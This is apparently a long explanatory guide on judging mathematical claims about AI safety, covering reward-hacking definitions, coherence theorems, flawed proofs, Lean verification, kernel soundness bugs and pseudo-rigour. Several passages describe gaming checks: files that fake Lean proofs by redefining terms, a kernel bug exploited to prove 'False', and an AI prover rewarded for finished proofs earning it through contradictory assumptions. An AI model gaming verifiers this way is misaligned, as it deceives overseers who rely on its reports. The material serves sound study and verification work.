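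If the AI is limited to finitely many policies, a proxy can be imperfect but unhackable. The original version of this second theorem required only that two of the policies behave differently, which isn't enough. If there are exactly two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with that ranking or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by representing each policy as a point and requiring that the points not all lie on one line. A point's coordinates are how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state.

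Other researchers have defined hacking by how bad the result is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which takes a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The proxy in the table can't be hackable in this sense, since maximising it leads to the best action. This definition is closer to what people ordinarily fear, but it considers only the policy that fully maximises the proxy, so a training run that stops partway could still cause harm. To judge a claim that some reward is "provably hackable", a reader needs to know which definition the proof uses and how much true reward is at stake.

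### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the action with the highest average. Many writers on AI risk have argued that sufficiently capable agents will behave this way, and that such agents would seek power or resist shutdown. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to model agents as utility maximisers.

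Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will therefore waste a lot of money on taxis. More generally, the theorems are supposed to show that an agent without a consistent preference ordering must follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

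In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found that none of them establishes this. In the most famous one, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Other cited results concern degrees of belief and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

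Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, called a preferential gap. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Someone who was indifferent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. No assignment of utilities can represent a preferential gap, because if the egg and the album have equal utility, the egg plus a dollar must have more than the album.

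Such an agent might lose money through trades it doesn't mind making. If A is the egg plus a dollar, A− is the plain egg, and B is the album, the agent might trade A for B and then B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A− and keep the album. Thornley proves that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. The rule also never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

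Some critics objected mainly to the title, arguing that plenty of coherence theorems exist if the term covers any theorem of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour has that kind of consistency". One commenter proved a small one: if an agent can always name the price it would pay to swap one world for another, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences cannot run in a circle. The commenter pointed out that this proof assumes completeness without saying so, because an agent with a price for every swap has no gaps in its preferences. The commenter and the author eventually agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether leaving out "with complete preferences" is a serious error or the normal loss in turning mathematics into English. It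 is serious for someone who wants to predict how an AI will behave, because whether the AI will have complete preferences is a large part of what they need to find out.

A better objection is that "can be represented as" describes an agent's choices, whatever goes on inside it. An agent that follows Thornley's rule has to remember what it turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it will refuse to trade B for A−, just as if it had valued A and B equally all along. After enough decisions, it might look very like a utility maximiser to an observer. Thornley grants that an agent with a single gap differs very little from a utility maximiser, but replies that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently. He also thinks the difference could be useful, because incomplete preferences might make it possible to build capable agents that don't care whether people shut them down.

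*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses an agent's revealed preferences, meaning which state it moves to when it could have moved to another, rather than inner preferences or money pumps. The agent moves between states in a world without chance, and only the final state has value. Suppose it can move anywhere at every step but always stays where it is. Whichever state it is in, it chooses that state over all the others, so its behaviour is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. The paper proves that a policy is optimal only for equal values exactly when inconsistent choices like these link all the final states together.

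The restriction to final states keeps the theorem from being trivial. If an agent may also value what happens along the way, then any behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour.

Even with the restriction, the theorem's standard for coherence is low. Suppose there are 100 final states and one of them is an explosion. An agent that leaves the explosion whenever it is there, and otherwise stays put, is optimal for values that give the explosion 0 and everything else 1. It therefore counts as coherent, but it is nothing like the single-minded planner in arguments about AI risk. The theorem also involves no uncertainty, so it cannot show that an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell call it a toy for that reason, though they expect its lesson about long-range goals to generalise.

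The prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility may still be right, but it needs support from outside these theorems. *Math for AI safety* offers some, noting that reinforcement learning builds an objective into training through the reward. It also warns that no existing theory predicts from the training process which utility function, if any, describes the finished agent.

Experiments could help if they test the right property. *Utility Engineering* (2025) studies language models' preferences and calls them coherent when they are complete and transitive. Making a model pick one of two options does not by itself show that its preferences are complete, because a model with a preferential gap between the options will also pick one. The experimenter would need to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the choice changes.

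## Checking the proof by hand

The third check is whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A reader who knows some university mathematics but not the subfield usually can't confirm every line, but can check the places where errors are common.

### Four tests

1. Find where the proof uses each assumption. If no step needs a certain assumption, the proof works just as well without it, and the theorem may not be about what its title suggests. If the proof relies on an earlier theorem, check that theorem's conditions too.
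2. Try the smallest and most extreme cases, such as one agent, two states, or a probability of 0 or 1. If the theorem fails there, the proof contains an error, even if the reader can't find it.
3. Slow down at steps marked "clearly" or "obviously", and at steps that come with no reason at all.
4. Ask whether the same argument would prove something known to be false.

Small cases can be a powerful way to check a proof. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) paraphrase a theorem from a 2021 machine-learning conference paper whose proof has a flawed step. The theorem concerns a neural network that reads diagrams made of boxes and arrows. The network computes a code for each box from the box's label and the codes of the boxes with arrows into it. It then combines the codes of the boxes that have no arrows out into one summary. According to the theorem, two different diagrams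 always get different summaries if the functions inside the network never give the same output for different inputs.

Two small diagrams show that the theorem, at least as paraphrased, is false. In the first, one box labelled "a" has arrows to two boxes labelled "b". In the second, there are two boxes labelled "a", each with an arrow to its own box labelled "b". Every final box in either diagram is labelled "b" and has one arrow into it, from a box labelled "a", so all the final boxes get the same code. Each diagram's summary combines two copies of that code, so the summaries are identical, even though the first diagram has three boxes and the second has four. The mistake in the proof is the step from equal summaries to the same final boxes, because equal summaries only require the codes to match.

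A computer can try small cases of a formula much faster than a person can. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) discusses mistakes by prominent mathematicians and by its own author, and how software such as Maple or Sage could have helped catch them earlier.

A gap at an "obvious" step doesn't always mean the theorem is false. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Euclid's first proof in the *Elements* assumes that two circles cross if each passes through the other's centre. They do cross, and an extra axiom repairs the proof.

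### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Many arguments about AI risk would lose a premise if machine learning could not produce human-level AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove roughly this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

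They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A string of n bits describes each situation s. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D of situations paired with behaviours, and must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

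Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large. Ingenia's probability of success only has to meet the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Their proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which they admit is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. An instance of it supplies pairs (x, y), where x is n bits long and y is a single bit, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Van Rooij and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara the result that this is intractable.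 They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on pairs from this instance to get a program A.
4. Test A on new pairs. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
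6. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M cannot exist.

The proof handles extreme cases well. For example, if y is random, M cannot succeed and may return nonsense, but the nonsense then fails the test on new pairs, so the procedure still gives the right answer.

No step in the proof uses the assumption that the data describe people. The third step runs M on whatever pairs the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, so the argument works only if M can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy raised this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). His central complaint is that D means human behaviour in the informal argument but an arbitrary distribution in the formal proof. A method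 could learn human behaviour well but fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, and this would not contradict the proof.

The "would it prove too much?" test makes this easy to see. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step of the proof still works. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, but a neural network did so in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet's photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability concerns how the work grows as inputs get larger. That reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, which is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This task is easy for images of any size, yet the same argument would "prove" it intractable.

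The theorem is that for every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails. The headline depends on a different claim, that every fast learning method fails on human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this to the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. The problem is NP-complete in general but easy for formulas built only from two-term clauses, so its general hardness doesn't show that a particular formula is hard.

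Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia perfect data, free choice of method and a very low bar for success. Those concessions make the problem easier, but requiring the method to work on every distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more, so the result isn't a lower bound.

One way to try to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, but Guerzhoy thinks it is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Another way would be to find some part of human behaviour that no method can learn. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their input beyond recognition. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the written working, or code for the same algorithm. If the data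 leave out a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text, but that failure is weak evidence about intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make a learning method good at some kinds of data, as convolutional networks are with natural images.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and its first author both treat it as significant that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it in a reasonable time. This does restrict D, but it still allows distributions full of gibberish that no human would produce.

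By 2026 the critique had appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. The workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates what the proof does show, which is that under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are functions that such systems cannot feasibly learn. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. The critique is correct, and unless someone supplies the missing link to human behaviour, the theorem gives no reason to expect that human-level AI is infeasible. This doesn't show that human-level AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

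### A security proof that was wrong for 14 years

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem drew an objection within months. In cryptography, a flawed proof lasted much longer, even though engineers relied on it.

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect tampering. It was presented at the Asiacrypt conference in 2004 with a proof of security, and became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), Inoue and Minematsu showed that an attacker who has the encryption of one message, and knows almost all of its text, can forge another message that the recipient will accept as genuine. They confirmed that the attack works on OCB2's reference code.

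The error was in how the proof combined two results. OCB2 uses a component called XEX*, which is secure only under certain technical restrictions on its use. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that OCB2 sometimes violates them. The guarantee for XEX* was sound, but it didn't cover every way OCB2 used it. A reader who listed the restrictions and checked them against each place where OCB2 uses XEX* might have found the flaw. This kind of error is different from a gap in the model, which lets an attack succeed even though the proof is sound.

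Other attacks soon followed the first. Inoue and Minematsu had written that their attacks did not break OCB2's privacy. By 16 November, Iwata (2018) had built on their work and a further attack by Bertram Poettering to recover the contents of encrypted messages when the attacker can request both encryptions and decryptions, as described in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*. The four researchers published their combined results in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2020. The original attacks do not work on the related methods OCB1 and OCB3.

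Two days after the first attack on OCB2, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein called the story "terrifying" (Bernstein 2018). He had reason to, because conference review, an international standard and 14 years of study had all failed to expose the error. But these were not independent checks. Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed OCB2 was secure because of its proofs, and anyone who trusted it for that reason added no evidence that the proofs were correct.

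A theorem's age is good evidence that it is correct only if people spent that time checking the steps or trying to break the result, and the age alone doesn't show whether they did. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* gives two examples of errors that lasted for years in pure mathematics. Alfred Kempe's false proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for more than a decade. Waraskiewicz published a theorem in 1937 and Choquet generalised it in 1944, but Bing found a counterexample in 1948. So even later work that builds on a theorem is weak evidence that somebody has checked it.

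### How often are published proofs wrong?

Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Math Reviews*, once remarked that proofs are wrong "half the time". That was his impression, and few measurements exist.

In the best available study, Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues, then used it again to remove suspected false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.66 errors per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one potentially substantive error, a category that includes invalid proofs and incorrect formulas in main results.

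The researchers then reviewed 316 of the reported errors themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and the system found 60% of them, including two-thirds of the mathematical ones. So the count probably misses many errors. But it includes typos in formulas, and the sample wasn't limited to papers with theorems, so the study doesn't measure what share of proofs fail.

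*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) ran an AI checker on mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 11.4% in dynamical systems and 13.6% in history and overview papers. These numbers deserve little weight, because Rivin reports no systematic human check of the errors and the paper's totals conflict. The abstract gives over 37,000 papers, the conclusion gives over 65,000, and the figures for the separate fields add up to 48,996. The system also flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it marked its own mathematics as wrong too.

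An error count that no person has checked may depend more on the checker than on the papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three flagged most articles, and one flagged almost all of them. The answers varied much more by model than by journal. A spot check found that some of the reported errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

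AI checkers can also miss serious errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each undermining a key claim, into peer-reviewed papers. The best checker, GPT-5, found only 39.1% of them with ten guesses for each. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics and probably miss fewer. None of these four studies measured how often AI-written proofs are wrong.

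Because errors are common, finding one is not by itself a reason to dismiss a theorem. The reader should try to correct the error and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### When to ask a specialist

The four tests can expose a bad proof, but they can't establish that a proof is correct. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group's *AI and ML* thread, who did not feel comfortable with complexity theory, read van Rooij and colleagues' proof and was "unable to find a fault" in it. That is understandable, because the reduction works if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A reader can ask where the proof uses human data without knowing any complexity theory, but checking Hirahara's theorem requires a great deal of it, and a non-specialist should not attempt it.

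It's generally time to stop when the next step relies on a theorem whose conditions the reader cannot restate in their own words. It's also time to stop after finding what looks like a fatal error in a result that many specialists use, because a misread definition is a likely explanation. If a proof passes all four tests but an expensive or dangerous decision depends on it, someone qualified should check every line, unless a computer has already done so.

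Specialists are more likely to help with a narrow question. Answering "Is this proof right?" may take them weeks, but an expert could probably say within minutes whether anyone has proved the exact step in doubt, for example if asked "Does Hirahara's result still hold if the pairs have to come from human behaviour?"

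## What a computer-checked proof settles

A computer can check every line of a proof, which is most of what a specialist would do. Such a check would very likely have exposed the error in OCB2's security proof, because the author must show that an earlier theorem's conditions hold each time the proof uses it. But it would not have exposed the problem with the theorem that human-like intelligence is too hard to learn, because the reduction works and the problem is the gap between the formal statement and the headline claim.

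### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Definitions fix what each term means, and a formal statement combines those terms into an exact claim. A proof derives the claim step by step. Authors usually write short commands that search for the steps, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be right, so it doesn't matter whether a person, an AI or a faulty search program produced the proof.

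Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library that experts review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Hales also describes how much less human labor formal proofs now take. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. So when a proof is now said to be "checked in Lean", it's quite possible that nobody has read the code.

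Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such claims in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Does the statement match?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that reads, in words, "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ." This compiles because it is well formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's AI proved, which requires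 a, b and c to be greater than zero.

A mathematician who knows some Lean would spot that slip at once, and learning that much Lean need not take long. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough to check later that Lean versions of Taylor's papers were correct.

Other statements are much harder to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against slips like the one with zero, which make a theorem false and therefore unprovable,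 but no evidence against slips that weaken a theorem, since those make it easier to prove.

Sometimes the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by its AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

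Even if the statements match, the written proof may differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Buzzard and six other specialists in formal proof still see little doubt that the result is correct (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who adapts the written argument to a new problem is relying on reasoning that Lean never checked.

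### Does the code prove it?

Compiling means that Lean processes all the files without an error. A large project needs powerful hardware to compile. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of his machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

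Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will only give a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which needs no proof and could be the theorem itself. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and it detects both. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms.

The command doesn't expose altered definitions. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is a prime number. The axiom list catches two of these six. Running the kernel afterwards catches a third, which had skipped it. The other three change what a symbol or term means. They pass every kernel check, including one by a separately written kernel, and a reader can catch them only by reading the definitions.

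For a large project, someone can write a short file containing only the intended statement, and a tool called Comparator checks that the project proves exactly that statement. Lean's official manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends using Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A person still has to read the short file and the definitions it uses.

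### Can the kernel be wrong?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof had no "sorry" and the kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

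Lean's creator explained the bug a week later, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Some data types contain themselves inside another type, and the kernel handles them by building a simpler auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it, so an author could hide a malformed expression in that parameter. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

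Comparator alone did not protect against the bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Independent checkers, separately written programs that recheck the finished proof, offer better protection. The main one, nanoda, checked the spot that the kernel missed. But a week-old copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its handling of these types was ported from the kernel's. De Moura advises keeping both the kernel and the external checker up to date.

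The developers have since added more checks. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released in September, fixed three further kernel flaws that AI-driven testing had found. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura, 2026). One of these kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in that proof is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so the assurance is slightly circular. A compiler bug could also undermine con-leche, so its developer made a second version in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

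Some trust is unavoidable. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a kernel is a program, so "this kernel never accepts a false proof" is the same kind of claim as "this AI never does harm". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of the relevant strength can prove its own consistency, so every such proof rests on something unproved. This worry is very small compared with the usual doubts about a safety theorem's assumptions. Deliberate cheating by AI provers also seems rare so far. Breitner, who created con-leche, reported in December in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

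### A proof that nobody can explain

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines, with no paper explaining the argument.

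A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered each of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

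Yet in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) observed on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that number a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

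On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, is a much shorter derivation but is also incomplete, because it leaves out a necessary bound. The theorem is still established, because the checks did not require anyone to understand the argument.

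In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a Lean-verified claim without studying it is basically an appeal to authority. For most people it is, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, and several people did so with different software. Those repeated checks are much stronger evidence than OCB2's long-standing reputation was.

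An unreadable proof would be a bigger drawback for a safety theorem than for the Riemann hypothesis, because real AI systems rarely meet a theorem's assumptions exactly. Someone who understands the proof can often tell whether a small violation weakens the conclusion slightly or destroys it. Someone who doesn't can delete an assumption and see whether the code still compiles, but this shows only whether the proof uses the assumption at all. A theorem that explicitly allows for error is better. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues does this with δ, the agent's permitted shortfall.

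### A vacuous theorem about safe agents

The Riemann proof had a great advantage because experts had already agreed on the statement to be proved. Mathlib has no vetted definitions of "aligned", "safe" or "honest", so authors write their own, and a reader has to read those definitions.

Suppose an agent receives messages and either complies with each one or refuses it. A message may be harmful or harmless, and it may come from the agent's owner or from someone else. All four combinations are possible. An author defines an agent as safe if it meets two conditions:

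- It refuses every harmful message.
- It complies with every message from its owner.

Each condition sounds reasonable. The author then proves that every safe agent is honest:

1. Let A be a safe agent, and let m be a harmful message from A's owner.
2. A refuses m, because m is harmful.
3. A complies with m, because m comes from the owner.
4. A cannot do both, so we have a contradiction.
5. Anything follows from a contradiction. Therefore A is honest.

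Every step of the proof is valid. A Lean version takes a few lines, and every correct kernel will accept it. It needs no suspicious axioms, and Comparator will confirm that it proves exactly what the author stated. But the theorem is vacuous, because no agent can meet the definition of "safe". The proof never uses the meaning of "honest", so the same five steps show that every safe agent is dishonest.

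The contradiction is easy to see here, but it would be hard to see if the two conditions were hundreds of lines apart. A good test is to ask for proof of a second theorem, that at least one safe agent exists. No one could prove that theorem for this definition, so the definition would have to change. One repair is to make the second condition "It complies with every *harmless* message from its owner." Then an agent that refuses harmful messages and complies with all others is safe. The proof of honesty now fails at its third step, as it should, because nothing in the definition concerns honesty.

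The second theorem should show that the first theorem's assumptions can all hold at once, because assumptions that are each possible alone may still conflict. The example it uses should also be a useful agent, not one that refuses every message.

Vacuous theorems are a particular risk when an AI writes both the definitions and the proof. Contradictory assumptions make every conclusion easy to prove, so an AI rewarded for finished proofs can earn the reward by using such assumptions, whether or not anyone intends it.

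### Lean and AI safety so far

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about the four axioms of expected utility is often cited in AI safety, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves it in Lean. The paper also defines in Lean what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences, and describes the proof as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment "with mathematical guarantees".

The kernel checked that the theorem follows from the axioms, which mathematicians have known since the 1940s. People dispute whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, especially completeness, and the Lean proof takes the axioms as given. The kernel also cannot check whether the definition of aligned preferences captures what people want from an AI. So the formalisation gives other researchers something exact to build on, but provides almost no new evidence that any AI system is or could be aligned.

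Lean could be more useful for making assumptions visible. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool in which AI agents translate a paper's proofs into Lean, following the paper's own steps. Wang tested it on the uncorrected versions of three published statistics papers that later received public corrections. In each paper, the tool found the known error at the step identified in the correction. The tool marks a result as "verified conditionally" if the proof works but depends on something unproved, and it lists each unproved input as a named hypothesis.

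A report of that kind on van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning human-like intelligence would list Hirahara's hardness result as a hypothesis, and a reader could quickly see that no hypothesis mentions people.

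## Recognising mathematics that only looks rigorous

Some papers have definitions, numbered theorems and proofs, but their symbols have no fixed meaning or their conclusions don't follow. Lean rejects a proof that uses an undefined symbol, but a proof in a PDF can contain one. Looking for the error in this pseudo-rigorous mathematics can take hours, because often every step is too vague to be wrong. It is quicker to look for a few common signs.

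### Signs of pseudo-rigour

Undefined symbols are the easiest sign to spot. Suppose a paper defines an AI's alignment as A = V × C², where V is "value fidelity" and C is "coherence". If the paper doesn't explain how to measure V and C, nobody can calculate A for a real chatbot. And if C² could be changed to C³ without changing any later argument, those arguments don't depend on the equation.

Probabilities and entropies need a probability space, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The claim "The entropy of human values is high" uses a technical term without specifying the outcomes, so the p in the formula for entropy, −Σ p log p, is undefined. The claim could mean that people differ a lot from one another or that one person is very unsure, and the entropy would be a different number in each case.

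Some theorems merely restate their assumptions. If an author defines a robust AI as one that no attacker can defeat, and then proves that robust AIs survive every attack, the proof is valid but adds nothing to the definition. A reader can catch this by substituting the definitions into the assumptions and the conclusion and comparing them. Every theorem's conclusion is in some sense already contained in its assumptions, but deriving it should take more than unpacking definitions. Turing's proof meets this test, because the definition of a program doesn't make it obvious that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt.

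An author may also borrow a famous theorem without checking its conditions. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers consistent formal systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Anyone who applies it to a chatbot has to explain what the chatbot's axioms are. An unchecked condition shows only that the argument is missing a step. The security proof of OCB2 was real mathematics by competent cryptographers, and it also failed because of unchecked conditions.

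Good mathematicians leave gaps of all these kinds by accident, but a reader can usually supply the missing definition and the theorem still holds. In a pseudo-rigorous paper, every definition a reader could supply makes the theorem either false or trivial.

### A meaningless equation and its readers

After moving from pure mathematics to social science, Kimmo Eriksson came to suspect that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, 88% of them master's degrees. Each person read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. As printed in the maths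 magazine Plus, the sentence presented a mathematical model, T_PP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fT_Pd_f, "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
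| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

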